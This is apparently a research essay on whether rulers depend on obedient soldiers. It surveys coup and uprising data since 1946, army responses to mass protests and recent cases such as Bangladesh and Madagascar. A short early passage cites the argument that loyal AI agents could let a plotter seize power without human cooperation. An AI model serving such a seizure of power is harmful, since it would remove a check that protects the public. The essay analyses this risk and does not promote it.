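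Tullock would answer la Boétie that each person's own service to a tyrant makes almost no difference. Caplan adds two obstacles to revolt. Even when everyone knows that the majority hates the ruler, someone has to act first, and a prudent dictator punishes first movers harshly. And if overthrowing him carries a 10 percent chance of death, people will put up with any policy that seems less bad than that risk.

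If this is what protects dictators, most of them never face a crowd large enough to test their soldiers, and making the soldiers perfectly reliable would change little. But Tullock expects no revolution as long as the dictator keeps the loyalty of the military and is ready to use force. Tullock's citizen stays home partly because he believes soldiers will shoot. If people came to doubt that, joining a revolt would become less dangerous, so Tullock's argument partly depends on the soldiers being loyal.

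Tullock's citizen stays at home even if he expects everyone else to march. In a coordination problem, by contrast, people will act if they expect enough others to act, but not otherwise. An officer's public refusal to shoot matters much more in a coordination problem, because it could persuade thousands of people at once that the revolt will succeed.

Coordination problems also protect governments from plotters. *Extreme power concentration*, another LessWrong post, argues that a plotter with loyal AI agents would no longer need to coordinate soldiers and officials. So the difficulty of acting together may be a reason to worry less about AI helping dictators keep power, but it is a reason to worry more about AI helping someone seize it.

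### How the claims can fail separately

Even if armies rarely refuse to defend rulers, their refusals can be decisive. Suppose 100 rulers face mass protests. In one scenario, armies refuse to defend 30 of them, but 28 would have fallen even with loyal troops, so refusal changes two outcomes. In another, armies refuse to defend only five, but all five would otherwise have survived, so refusal changes five outcomes even though armies are more loyal.

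The claim that tyrants have seldom lacked willing enforcers could be true even if regular armies often refused orders, because a ruler might send militias instead. It could also be false even if most armies obeyed, because there might be a few acts that nobody would carry out and that rulers knew not to order. Similarly, people might be quite good at organising revolts and still lose because the army shoots, in which case the obedience of enforcers would explain most of what keeps dictators in power. Evidence for one of these claims is therefore weak support for the others.

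### The middle position

Some people may accept much of the sceptical case and still value the enforcer check, because the few moments that refusal decides are important. A ruler who can usually rely on his soldiers, and usually replace those who refuse, may still face one crisis in which a crowd has gathered, the only troops nearby are reluctant and he has no time to find others. If those troops won't fire, a regime that might have lasted for decades can end in a few days. On this view, automating force would change nothing in most years but would remove one of the few ways a tyranny can end.

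A second Lawfare article makes the related moral case that American service members need not always obey if courts, politicians and citizens have failed to stop a government that sends the military to attack civil society. It says they should refuse passively and accept punishment. The author calls this guidance for emergencies, not a structural remedy. The argument is about what soldiers ought to do, so it isn't evidence of how many would refuse.

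The middle position is easy to defend with dramatic cases chosen in hindsight. A stronger defense needs a way to identify decisive moments without relying on the fact that the ruler fell. The position's practical importance depends on how often such moments occur and how much longer the regimes they end would otherwise have lasted.

The sceptics, the defenders of the check and those in between part company on five questions:

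| Question | What would move the sceptics | What would move the defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Do armies obey when rulers order them against crowds? | Armies often refuse, including under rulers who looked secure | Armies nearly always obey, even when soldiers have ties to the crowd |
| Does refusal bring rulers down? | Rulers with money and allies fall soon after their troops refuse | Rulers in similar trouble fall just as often when their troops stay loyal |
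| Can rulers replace enforcers who refuse? | Rulers give up a crackdown because they can't find anyone to carry it out | Rulers routinely finish the job with other units or militias |
| Why do people stay at home? | Large crowds gather often, and loyal troops defeat them | Revolts remain rare even where people know that the troops are unreliable |
| Why do leaders decline to use force? | Leaders who still believe in the system hold back because they doubt their troops | Leaders who are sure of their troops hold back anyway |

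## What has removed dictators from power since 1946

The people who forced dictators out after the Second World War usually came from inside the regime, and many of them were officers. If enforcers nearly always obeyed, few dictators would have lost power to them.

### Counting the leaders who fell

Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, counted 316 authoritarian leaders who held office for at least a day between 1946 and 2008 and lost it by non-constitutional means. He left out natural deaths and exits that followed a set procedure, such as an election, a vote by a ruling body or a hereditary succession, because a leader who leaves that way may have agreed to go. He could determine how 303 of the 316 fell:

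| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders (a coup, in Svolik's terms) | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Stepping down under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Coups remain by far the most common cause of dictators' removal even after excluding leaders who lasted less than a year, who may have been easier to overthrow.

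Svolik counts any removal by regime insiders as a coup, whether or not they were armed. He includes the overthrow of Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana by officers in 1966, but also Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Khrushchev's party colleagues removed him without military force. Svolik's count of 205 coups therefore overstates how many dictators were removed by their own enforcers.

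But even if armed men carried out only half of the 205 coups, they still removed slightly more dictators than the 98 brought down by uprisings, public pressure, assassins and foreign armies combined. Enforcers also mattered in some of the uprisings. Svolik treats the 1989 fall of Romania's Nicolae Ceaușescu as a defeat by the masses, but it came after the army refused to keep using force against them.

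Coups are evidence against the view that enforcers simply do what a ruler tells them. A sceptic can still say that officers who launch coups needn't object to repression, but would then be accepting that rulers aren't safe from their enforcers and claiming only that the public benefits little from coups.

### Why other counts give different shares

Of all the autocratic leaders who fell between 1950 and 2012, a third fell to coups by soldiers or other insiders, and only 7 percent to nonviolent mass protest. Croissant and colleagues cite these figures from *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2014), which updated Svolik's data through 2012.

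Most of the gap comes from which exits each researcher counts. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz also include dictators who died in office, lost elections or reached the end of their terms. For example, if coups removed 200 dictators, other kinds of force or pressure removed 100, and 300 died in office or left under the rules, coups would make up two thirds of the forced exits but one third of all exits. Svolik's share is the better guide to who overthrows dictators, and the lower share is the better guide to how dictators usually leave office. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz also define a coup more narrowly than Svolik, as an illegal seizure of power by the military.

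Counting regimes instead of leaders changes the totals again. Geddes and colleagues identify 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They record a change of leader when one general replaces another from the same inner circle, and the end of a regime when the new general brings in a different leadership group, such as officers from another ethnic group.

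Argentina shows how much the number of coups depends on whether researchers count leaders or regimes. Three generals held the presidency in turn while the military governed from 1966 to 1973. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz point out in *The Foreign Policy Essay* that coups toppled two of the three. Counting leaders gives two dictators overthrown by their own side, while counting regimes gives one military government and no coup, because that government ended when it let its opponents win an election and take office.

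Counting regimes can also raise the total. Bolivia had military men or former officers in charge for nearly all of 1964 to 1979, which might look like one long dictatorship. Geddes and colleagues count three regimes, because the people around the ruler changed:

- General René Barrientos governed until 1969 with a populist faction of the army and civilian allies.
- A junta of senior commanders then ruled until 1971.
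- Colonel Hugo Banzer overthrew it with the help of a right-wing faction of the army and two political parties, and set up a regime under his personal control.

Researchers also disagree about how large a change must be to count as the end of a regime. Geddes and colleagues treat the Iranian monarchy as a single regime from 1925 to 1979. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, split it at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and at the coup of 1953, which removed an elected prime minister and left the Shah ruling in person. With this lower threshold, they find 925 regimes where Geddes and colleagues find 280 autocratic regimes and 207 periods of democracy. The percentage of regimes ended by coups therefore depends on which dataset is used.

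Two other datasets help connect the levels. Archigos, by Hein Goemans, Kristian Gleditsch and Giacomo Chiozza, records when the leaders of nearly every country entered and left office, whether they left by the usual rules, and what happened to them afterwards. Colpus, which John Chin, David Carter and Joseph Wright introduced in *The Varieties of Coups D'état* (2021), separates coups that change the regime from those that only reshuffle its leaders. The two Argentine coups belong in the second group.

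### Which rulers are in danger

The chance that a ruler loses office in a given year measures his danger better than the share of exits from each cause. If only one dictator fell by force in fifty years, and soldiers removed him, coups would account for all forced exits even though dictators were rarely in danger. Geddes and colleagues calculate the yearly chance from leader data, leaving out natural deaths and foreign invasions. It is about 5 percent in monarchies and between 16 and 20 percent in military dictatorships, where officers govern together and can constrain the ruler.

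If these rates stayed constant, a monarch would have about a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years, and a military dictator facing an 18 percent risk each year would have about a 14 percent chance. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz compare coups in military regimes to votes of no confidence in a parliament. So enforcers check a leader most effectively when they also run the government, which may do little to protect the people they govern.

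Svolik's theory helps explain why some dictators escape the danger. A dictator's allies can stop him from taking more power only by threatening to remove him. They can't be sure an attempt would succeed, so they may let a small power grab pass. If he gets away with several, he may become too strong for them to remove. Svolik calls such rulers established autocrats and expects them to be uncommon, but to appear in all kinds of dictatorship. They usually lose power because of something outside their inner circle. A foreign army removed Saddam Hussein, an uprising removed Muammar Gaddafi, and Joseph Stalin died of a stroke.

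This makes a high rate of coups less comforting. Insiders mostly overthrow rulers who haven't yet subdued them, while the men who did the most to concentrate power in their own hands often kept it for decades. This reasoning is partly circular, because it is easiest to tell that a ruler was safe from a coup after nobody has managed to overthrow him. Still, several of the worst tyrants of the period had little to fear from a coup by the end of their rule.

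What happens to rulers who lose power also affects how current rulers behave. Geddes and colleagues find that 69 percent of leaders in personalist dictatorships, where one man controls policy and appointments, were exiled, imprisoned or killed after losing office, compared with 37 percent in regimes run by a dominant party. A ruler who expects prison has a strong reason not to mistreat the people who could put him there. But he also has a reason to keep power by any means, and Geddes and colleagues suggest that this is partly why personalist dictators seldom negotiate their departure and start more wars than other autocrats.

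### Fewer coups and more revolts

Soldiers have become less of a threat to dictators since the Cold War. Military coups removed about half of the autocrats who left office in the 1960s and 1970s, but fewer than 10 percent in the decade before 2012. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz find that the share removed by revolts, meaning mass protests, uprisings, strikes or riots, tripled from 4 percent during the Cold War to 12 percent after it. That share reached a quarter between 2010 and 2012, but those years include the Arab uprisings, so they are probably not typical.

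Revolts haven't made up for the decline in coups. The two together accounted for roughly half of all exits in the 1960s and 1970s, but more recently for about a fifth. Most autocrats now leave power in other ways, including civil wars, elections, term limits and death.

The decline in coups is more simply explained by there being fewer military regimes than by soldiers becoming more obedient. Military regimes made up 38 percent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 but less than 10 percent by 2014, and coups are the main way such regimes change their leaders. Foreign governments also began to punish coups by cutting aid, although not very consistently. The United States announced a suspension of military aid to Egypt after the 2013 coup and decided to resume part of it the next spring.

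The decline in coups may not be permanent either. Djuve and colleagues, whose data go back to 1789, find that coups have come in waves. They were relatively frequent in the 1840s and 1850s and again in the 1930s, before peaking in the 1960s and 1970s. Uprisings peaked around 1848 and in the 1920s, and have recently risen to nearly the same levels. A researcher whose data began in the 1970s would see mostly a fall in coups and a rise in uprisings, and might mistake either for a permanent trend.

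Coups have come back in Africa since 2020. allAfrica's *Mali* (2026) lists military takeovers in Mali, Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso (twice), Niger and Gabon. Officers also took over in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau in late 2025 and, outside Africa, in Myanmar in 2021. But soldiers in Mali in 2020, Burkina Faso in January 2022 and Niger in 2023 removed presidents who had won elections. The coups that look most like a check on a dictator are the one in Gabon, where the Bongo family had ruled since 1967, and the second one in Burkina Faso, where a captain removed the officer who had led the first eight months earlier.

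Dictators have fallen in other ways too. Mass protests drove out Sheikh Hasina of Bangladesh in August 2024. In Syria, Bashar al-Assad's army had fought for him through years of civil war but gave way within two weeks when rebels advanced on the capital in late 2024. These cases are too few and too varied to support new percentages, but they suggest that the low share of coups before 2012 is a bad forecast for the 2020s.

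### What comes after a coup

Coups rarely lead to democracy. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz find that democracy followed 45 percent of revolts that toppled an autocrat but only 10 percent of successful coups. Across all autocrats' exits from power between 1950 and 2012, the figure was 20 percent. Croissant and colleagues find six coups during mass protests, four of which put a new dictator in power.

Combining these rates with the shares of exits gives only a rough guide, because the definitions don't match exactly. Of every 100 autocrats who fell, about 33 fell to coups, and democracy followed in about three of those cases. About seven fell to nonviolent protest, and if democracy followed 45 percent of the time, that adds about three more democracies. This suggests that coups and protests have produced similar numbers of democracies, because coups have been so much more common. Of the roughly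 20 democracies that followed these 100 exits, about 14 came after other kinds of exit, such as lost elections.

Dictatorship in a country also tends to outlast any single regime. Geddes and colleagues find that the median autocratic regime lasted 14 years, while the median unbroken stretch of autocracy, measured with Polity scores, lasted 28. Military and personalist regimes lasted a median of only eight years, compared with 23 years for stretches of dictatorship in another dataset. A country under this kind of rule typically goes through two or three regimes before it becomes a democracy, if it ever does. In Bolivia, two regimes ended between 1964 and 1971, and the country was still a dictatorship.

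Researchers disagree about whether coups lead to democracy. Clayton Thyne and Jonathan Powell argue in *Coup d'état or Coup d'Autocracy?* that coups make authoritarian states more likely to democratise, especially those that otherwise seemed least likely to. They reason that new rulers who took power by force need legitimacy and a working economy, and that elections can help with both. Nikolay Marinov and Hein Goemans find in *Coups and Democracy* (2014) that successful plotters mostly stayed in power until about 1991, but that most coups in the following decade led to competitive elections within a few years.

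In *Are Coups Good for Democracy?* (2016), Derpanopoulos, Frantz, Geddes and Wright studied what happened after coups in autocracies. Democracy sometimes followed, but a new dictatorship followed more often, and state violence against citizens rose.

The two sides can both be right, because they are partly answering different questions. Suppose a dictatorship has a 2 percent chance of becoming a democracy in an ordinary year and a 10 percent chance in the year after a coup. The coup makes democracy five times as likely, but nine times out of ten the country is still a dictatorship. The increase matters for deciding whether to hope for a coup, but the 90 percent chance of continued dictatorship and the people the new rulers kill matter more for judging whether soldiers protect the public from tyranny.

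Marinov and Goemans attribute the improvement after 1991 to pressure from abroad, which pushed coup leaders to hold elections, particularly in countries that depended on aid. If that is right, donors were constraining the enforcers, and soldiers should not get the credit. An election held to please donors may not change much, and the pressure can weaken. Niger is a recent example. General Abdourahamane Tchiani seized power there in 2023, dissolved the political parties and extended his rule to at least 2030. On 29 August 2026 soldiers fought his forces in the capital for several hours in what looked like an attempt to overthrow him, according to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026). The defence ministry said that loyal forces had regained control. Tchiani evidently has reason to fear his own army, but he has not so far given up any power to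 civilians.

The evidence fits the view that enforcers constrain individual tyrants more than tyranny itself. An important exception is military dictatorship in the strict sense, where officers rule together. Geddes and colleagues find that it is the only type of autocracy more likely to give way to democracy than to a new autocracy. Military dictatorships usually end without coercion, through elections or rule changes. Nearly three quarters of autocracies that ended without coercion gave way to democracy, compared with fewer than one in five of those that ended by force. Personalist regimes, which are the least likely to democratise, mostly end by force.

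A professional army outlasts the government it ran, so officers who hand over power may still have some protection, which a fallen strongman lacks. This would explain why officers are more willing to negotiate. Geddes and colleagues warn, however, that their comparison doesn't control for other differences between countries, such as whatever produced one-man rule. Even if the pattern is causal, it involves officers giving up their own power rather than refusing to enforce someone else's.

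### Exits with hidden causes

These figures depend on someone recording the real reason a ruler left, and rulers often don't admit it. Erich Honecker said he was stepping down in East Germany in 1989 because of poor health, but his colleagues had pushed him out. When Slobodan Milošević of Serbia resigned in 2000, he cited a decision by the election commission and didn't mention the crowds protesting against him. Private threats from generals are harder to detect than protests, so the data probably understate how often enforcers forced a ruler out.

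Researchers sometimes disagree about how a ruler fell even when the events are public. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz include Hosni Mubarak among the rulers whom protesters unseated in 2011, while Croissant and colleagues class his removal as a coup. Both classifications are defensible, since the army acted because of the protests. For such cases, Djuve and colleagues record every process that contributed to a regime's end, along with the one they judge most important. Most datasets require a single cause, and that choice determines whether a case like Mubarak's counts as removal by protesters or by enforcers.

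Even carefully coded data on how dictators lost power omit the coups that never happened. Smith (2023) tests how government institutions change in response to leaders' beliefs about the risk of a mass revolt or a coup. A ruler who expects a coup might also bring a restless general into the cabinet or have him arrested. The ruler may then stay in office until he dies, and the data will record a natural death.

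## What armies did when ordered against peaceful crowds

Counts of how dictators lost power leave out the rulers who called on their soldiers and survived, so they can't show how often soldiers refuse. Croissant and colleagues listed 40 "dictators' endgames" between 1946 and 2014, crises in which a ruler needed the army, whatever the outcome. The army attacked the protesters in 19, shifted its loyalty in 15 and staged a coup in six.

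Armies therefore abandoned the ruler slightly more often than they defended him. Refusal would be much rarer if enforcers nearly always obeyed, but the proportion depends on how Croissant and colleagues chose the 40 crises.

### Which uprisings count as endgames

Croissant and colleagues started with NAVCO, a database of protest campaigns and armed rebellions, and kept mainly nonviolent campaigns of at least 1,000 people that demanded a new regime or fundamental change. They then dropped any campaign that met less than medium-scale repression, since an endgame begins only once the police have failed. They extended the list to 2014 from other sources, removed democracies, and checked case by case that the protests had threatened the regime and that the police had lost control. If a campaign lasted several years, they recorded only the army's first decision.

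This left 40 of 79 campaigns, though it isn't entirely clear what the 79 are. The journal article presents them as the extended list, but a later paper by the same researchers, which the German research institute GIGA published in 2019, dates them to 1946–2006. Ten of the 40 endgames happened after 2006, so if the later paper is right, only 30 of the 79 became endgames.

The dataset also includes only campaigns that faced substantial repression, so in all 40 cases some of the ruler's enforcers had already obeyed him. It shows whether the army obeyed too once the police, secret services or militias had failed.

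### What happened to the rulers and their countries

Croissant and colleagues list what followed each endgame. They count a country as a democracy if it scores at least 6 on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 to 10. Adding up their cases gives these totals:

| Army's first response | Cases | Leader gone within a year | Transition to democracy within three years | Democracy five years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
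| Repression | 19 | 12 (63%) | 5 (26%) | 5 (26%) |
| Loyalty shift | 15 | 13 (87%) | 12 (80%) | 12 (80%) |
| Coup | 6 | 6 (100%) | 2 (33%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| All | 40 | 31 (78%) | 19 (48%) | 18 of 39 (46%) |

Most rulers fell even when the army fired on the crowd. Croissant and colleagues attribute this mainly to pressure from inside the regime. In Poland in 1970, soldiers and police killed striking shipyard workers, and the Politburo soon removed the party leader, Władysław Gomułka. In Thailand in 1973 and 1992, the army shot demonstrators, the king intervened, and the prime minister resigned.

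The army's choice is linked more closely to whether democracy follows than to whether the ruler falls. Rulers fell in 87 percent of cases after a loyalty shift and 63 percent after repression, but countries were three times as likely to become democracies after a loyalty shift. The gap in democratization remains among countries whose rulers lost office within a year. Democracy followed within three years in 11 of 13 of these cases after a loyalty shift, five of 12 after repression and two of six after a coup. *The Extent of Military Involvement in Nonviolent, Civilian Revolts and Their Aftermath* similarly concludes that new regimes tend to be more democratic the less the army had to do with toppling the old one.

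Still, rulers whose armies fired were more likely to keep power. Seven of those 19 rulers were in office a year later, compared with two of the 21 whose armies didn't fire. Of those two, Ramiz Alia of Albania resigned after the opposition won the 1992 election, and Didier Ratsiraka of Madagascar lost a presidential runoff in 1993. So every ruler in the dataset whose army initially declined to defend him was gone within about two years, although some of them might have fallen anyway.

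Loyalty shifts don't always produce a secure democracy. In seven of the 14 countries where they occurred, the army kept significant privileges. South Korea's army stood aside in 1960 and overthrew the new democracy the next year. In Argentina and the Philippines, elected governments survived a series of coup attempts and mutinies.

### Which armies fired

Croissant and colleagues also record five conditions for each case. Their tables allow a comparison of how often armies repressed protests with and without each one:

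| Condition | Armies that repressed where it was present | Armies that repressed where it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| The military ran the government | 9 of 12 (75%) | 10 of 28 (36%) |
| Soldiers owed their posts to ethnicity, religion, region or kinship | 11 of 17 (65%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| The army had committed serious abuses under the regime | 14 of 25 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Another security agency balanced or spied on the army | 12 of 28 (43%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
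| The protest movement was socially diverse | 15 of 34 (44%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |

Military regimes are a poor test of whether the need for enforcers constrains rulers, since the soldiers are defending their own government. Without them, 18 of the remaining 28 armies, or 64 percent, declined to defend the ruler. This is probably the most relevant figure for judging how far a dictator can trust an army that doesn't govern. Brookings' *When do militaries undermine democratization* covers a broader set of 157 uprisings between 1945 and 2013, and similarly finds that armies that already held political power were far more likely to repress pro-democracy uprisings.

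Filling the army with loyalists seems to help a ruler. Outside military regimes, six of the ten armies selected for loyalty fired on the crowds, compared with four of the other 18. Loyalists have fewer ties to the protesters, and they expect to lose their careers or worse if the ruler falls.

South Korea shows that an army chosen for loyalty may fire on protesters in a distrusted region but not on a nationwide movement. The country's dictators favoured officers from their home province of Kyongsang. In May 1980, soldiers from that province put down protests in the city of Kwangju, in a rival region, and hundreds of people died. In 1987 the country had the same ruler, and Croissant and colleagues still class its army as chosen for loyalty, but the army did not repress that year's protests, which had spread to every region and included much of the urban middle class.

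The table gives little support to the idea that a movement's diversity stops soldiers from shooting. Fifteen of the 19 movements that armies attacked were diverse, and only six movements in the whole dataset were not. Croissant and colleagues conclude that diversity does little to predict how an army will react.

A record of abuse gives officers a reason to keep the ruler in power, because a new government might put them on trial. Armies such as Tunisia's, which had left repression to other agencies, had less to fear. Some armies did not fit this pattern. Argentina's had waged a secret campaign of killings against its own citizens, yet it retreated from power in 1982 after losing the Falklands War. The Polish army shot protesters in 1956, although it had no comparable record.

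There are too few cases to tell whether parallel forces make an army less likely to defend the ruler. Croissant and colleagues suggest that such forces may breed resentment, and the army shifted its loyalty in 11 of the 28 cases where they existed. Armies without a rival force appear more likely to defend the ruler, but eight of those 12 armies were in military regimes, which repress more anyway. Outside military regimes, armies repressed in nine of the 24 cases with a rival force and in one of the only four cases without one.

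The conditions are more informative together. Armies that were both chosen for loyalty and implicated in past abuses repressed in nine of 13 cases. Armies with neither trait repressed in three of 11, and two of those three were in military regimes. But dividing 40 cases among several conditions leaves few in each group. Researchers also had to rely on secondary sources to judge whether an army was full of loyalists, and they usually already knew how it had behaved, which could make the pattern look neater than it was.

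None of these conditions measures money directly. Eschenauer-Engler (2023), in *The Military and Autocratic Regime Crises*, adds it in a study of 24 peaceful uprisings between 1986 and 2011. She uses qualitative comparative analysis, a method that looks for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome, instead of estimating the average effect of each one. No single condition was enough to produce repression. Two combinations were:

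- The army was well rewarded and internally cohesive.
- The army was well rewarded, recruited along sectarian lines and included conscripts.

Armies refused orders to act against peaceful crowds when the ruler had not rewarded his soldiers well, whatever else was true of them. They also refused when they were divided and had not been recruited along social lines.

This fits the view that enforcers' obedience depends largely on what rulers give them. Croissant argues in BTI Blog's *Militaries Hold the Key to Power in a Dictator’s Endgame* that dictators fall because they failed to give their armed forces enough money and political influence. His team reached this view by modelling the ruler and his generals as bargainers who each pursue their own advantage. We can't learn much about conscience from the model, since it leaves out officers who refuse profitable orders on moral grounds.

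Rulers use threats as well as rewards. GIGA's *The Dictator's Endgame* summarises case studies of Burma in 1988, Sudan in 1985 and East Germany in 1989 that trace the fall of dictators partly to their failure to threaten disloyal generals with severe enough punishment. Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela used both. According to GIGA, he gave senior officers economic privileges while loyal intelligence services infiltrated the ranks, and dissident soldiers and their families faced arrest and torture.

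### How far loyalty is the norm

Endgames are rare, and the dataset leaves out the opposition that police deal with. Comparing the 21 armies that abandoned a ruler with all 79 campaigns lowers the rate of visible army refusal from about half to roughly a quarter. Including every strike and local protest that police broke up would lower it much further. But the lower rate doesn't mean that the army would have obeyed in the other campaigns, because a ruler who doubted his troops may have made concessions instead of giving the order.

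Recording only the first response also makes armies look more loyal than they turned out to be. Iran in 1978 counts as repression, although the army gave up the fight the following February. In Venezuela in 1958, part of the armed forces attacked the uprising, mutinies followed, and the dictator fled. In Mali in 1991, officers arrested President Moussa Traoré after soldiers had shot protesters for days. Large parts of the Libyan and Yemeni armies changed sides in 2011. If we count these five as failures too, armies eventually failed the ruler in 26 of 40 endgames.

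Romania in 1989 raises the opposite problem, because it is counted as a loyalty shift even though soldiers fired on crowds in Timișoara days before the army turned against Ceaușescu. Separating an army's first response from a later one is partly a matter of judgement, and reclassifying a few cases would turn a narrow majority of refusals into a narrow majority of repression.

Koehler and Albrecht (2019) use different criteria and count 77 endgames between 1945 and 2014. They require protests of more than 50,000 people or 3 percent of the population, lasting at least a week unless force or a resignation cut them short, but they don't require that the police had failed. They find 22 coups, or 29 percent of cases, compared with 15 percent in the smaller dataset. They also count Burma in 1988 and Venezuela in 1958 as coups, while Croissant and colleagues code both as repression. Both descriptions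 are reasonable for Burma, where the army seized power and shot protesters at the same time.

The cases also aren't independent. Four of the 15 loyalty shifts took place in communist Eastern Europe in 1989 and 1990, after the Soviet Union had made it clear that it would no longer rescue its allies. Without them, 19 of the remaining 36 armies repressed the protests, so the split stays close to even. Refusal was also less common before 1974, when only two of seven armies declined to defend the ruler, compared with 13 of 21 between 1974 and 1999 and six of 12 from 2000 to 2014.

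The word "refusal" can also suggest more sympathy for the protesters than the generals felt. GIGA argues that senior officers mainly want to keep their posts, their income and a united army, and that they change sides when they expect to keep these under a new government. These officers may still be responding to their men's reluctance. A general loses control of the army if half his troops ignore an order, so he may refuse to give it if he expects them to disobey. Datasets that record one decision for the whole army can't separate his motives from theirs.

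Officers acted most clearly out of self-interest when they staged coups. In Koehler and Albrecht's data, senior officers led 18 of the 22 coups during mass uprisings, whereas junior officers led 58 percent of all coup attempts between 1950 and 2018. Generals had the contacts to organise quickly and the most to lose from a revolution. Koehler and Albrecht describe coups during uprisings as attempts to save the old order by sacrificing the ruler. Of the countries where such a coup succeeded, 41 percent then became markedly less free, compared with 34 percent after other coups.

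Soldiers who refuse to shoot protesters for one ruler may shoot them for the next. Egypt's 2013 coup counts among the 21 cases in which the army didn't repress, but it removed an elected president, and security forces killed hundreds of his supporters in Cairo six weeks later. The dataset is therefore a more reliable guide to how often armies abandon rulers than to how often they spare protesters.

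### Uprisings since 2014

Croissant and colleagues kept the same 40 endgames in their 2024 book, so their record ends before several large uprisings. The table applies their definition to some of the best known, leaving aside Iran:

| Uprising | What the army did | What happened to the ruler | Does it fit the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria, 2019 | Its chief called for the president's removal | Resigned a week later | Yes |
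| Sudan, 2019 | Generals arrested the president | Lost power in the coup | Yes |
| Venezuela, 2019 | Backed the president | Stayed in office | Probably |
| Belarus, 2020 | Stayed loyal, while riot police and interior troops broke up protests | Stayed in office | Doubtful, since the police coped |
| Myanmar, 2021 | Shot people protesting against its own coup | The junta kept power | Yes |
| Bangladesh, 2024 | Enforced a curfew, then declined to fire on the final march | Fled to India | Yes |
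| Nepal, 2025 | Took control of the streets and helped to arrange an interim government | Resigned after police killed protesters | No, since Nepal was a democracy |
| Madagascar, 2025 | A unit joined the protesters, and its officers took power | Fled | Doubtful, since voters had elected him |
| Tanzania, 2025 | Deployed in support of the police | Sworn in for a new term within days | Doubtful, since it was brief and partly violent |

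Armies abandoned the ruler in three of the five cases that fit or probably fit, and defended him or themselves in the other two. This is close to the earlier split, but five cases can't show whether armies have become more or less loyal. Famous uprisings also aren't a fair sample, because successful ones attract more attention than ones that police quickly put down.

Algeria's army shifted its loyalty in 2019, but democracy did not follow. Protests began in February, when President Abdelaziz Bouteflika sought a fifth term. On 26 March the army chief, Ahmed Gaid Salah, asked the constitutional council to declare him unfit for office. GIGA notes that the army could present itself as the people's brother because civilian agencies had handled most repression since the civil war. The generals also used the crisis to sideline rivals, including the leaders of the intelligence service, and the regime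 outlasted Bouteflika's presidency.

In Sudan, hundreds of thousands of people gathered outside military headquarters in April 2019 and urged the army to turn against President Omar al-Bashir. Officers removed him on 11 April. In June, forces under the new military rulers attacked the protesters' camp in Khartoum and killed more than a hundred people. Civilians gained a share of power that summer, but another coup ended that arrangement in 2021.

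Bangladesh is the best recent evidence that a ruler's dependence on human enforcers can constrain tyranny, but it also shows how late that constraint can take effect. Police, paramilitary forces and supporters of the ruling party had killed hundreds of people before August 2024, and soldiers had been enforcing a curfew since July. Just before a huge march on the capital, the army's leaders finally told Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina that their troops would not fire on it. She left the country the next day.

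In Madagascar, a single army unit, CAPSAT, was enough to start the fall of President Andry Rajoelina. In October 2025 it announced that it would not shoot protesters and urged other soldiers to refuse as well. Its commander, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, replaced Rajoelina as the country's leader. The same unit had helped put Rajoelina in power in 2009.

In Belarus, the army's willingness to fire on protesters was never tested. After a disputed election in August 2020, hundreds of thousands of people marched against Alexander Lukashenko, and riot police beat and arrested thousands of them. The defence minister threatened to use the army, but Lukashenko didn't need it to fire on the crowds.

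## Whether refusal brings regimes down or follows their weakness

Every ruler in Croissant and colleagues' data whose army at first declined to defend him was out of office within about two years. The armies may have brought those rulers down, or they may have abandoned men who were about to fall anyway. Four explanations fit this pattern, and they imply different orders of events and different outcomes for similar rulers whose troops obey.

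| Explanation | What should come first | What should happen if the troops obey |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal topples the regime | Refusal, while the ruler still has money and allies | He survives |
| Weakness causes refusal and collapse separately | A lost war, an empty treasury, a lost patron or a dying ruler | He falls at about the same time |
| Weakness causes refusal, which causes collapse | The same kinds of trouble, then refusal | He survives, at least for a while |
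| Refusal and weakness feed each other | A small refusal or setback, then more of both | He survives if they obey early enough |

The order of events can rule out some explanations. If soldiers stopped obeying only after the ruler had fled, their refusal didn't drive him out. But the order can't show whether refusal brought down a weak ruler or merely accompanied his fall, because the weakness comes first in both cases. To determine that, we have to estimate what would have happened if the troops had obeyed.

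### Armies that break after the state weakens

The English writer Katharine Chorley published an early comparative study of armies in revolutions, *Armies and the Art of Revolution*, in 1943. According to *Armies and Revolutions*, a 1944 review in The Spectator, her main thesis was that the position of the armed forces generally decides whether a revolution succeeds. Chorley also thought that failure in war, to which she gave a chapter, did more than revolutionary propaganda to dissolve an army's discipline. On this view, an army could decide a government's fate at home because failure at the front had already undermined the army's discipline.

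The sociologist Diana Russell compared fifteen countries in *Rebellion, Revolution, and Armed Force* (1974) and found that mass rebellions didn't succeed while the armed forces stayed loyal. Disloyal soldiers may have brought the rulers down, but the same pattern would appear if disloyalty contributed nothing and soldiers always deserted rulers who were already about to fall.

In *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), the sociologist Theda Skocpol argued that the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions began when competition with stronger foreign powers broke the old state. She thought that a government without legitimacy could still survive popular revolt as long as its coercive organisations held together. Nicholas II of Russia faced revolution twice. In 1905, after losing a war against Japan, he made peace and crushed the revolt with an army that was still largely intact. In 1917 his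 army was still fighting Germany and had suffered millions of casualties. The garrison of the capital mutinied, and he abdicated within days. The comparison suggests that war weakened the army and that the army's collapse then ended his rule.

The political scientist Eva Bellin applied similar reasoning to governments that had survived. In *The Robustness of Authoritarianism in the Middle East* (2004), she argued that the region had resisted democratisation because its regimes had an unusual capacity and will to repress. She attributed this to four conditions: income from oil and other rents, foreign support, security forces built on personal ties, and low popular mobilisation. A poor economy needn't break the army, because a ruler short of money can pay his soldiers before anyone else.

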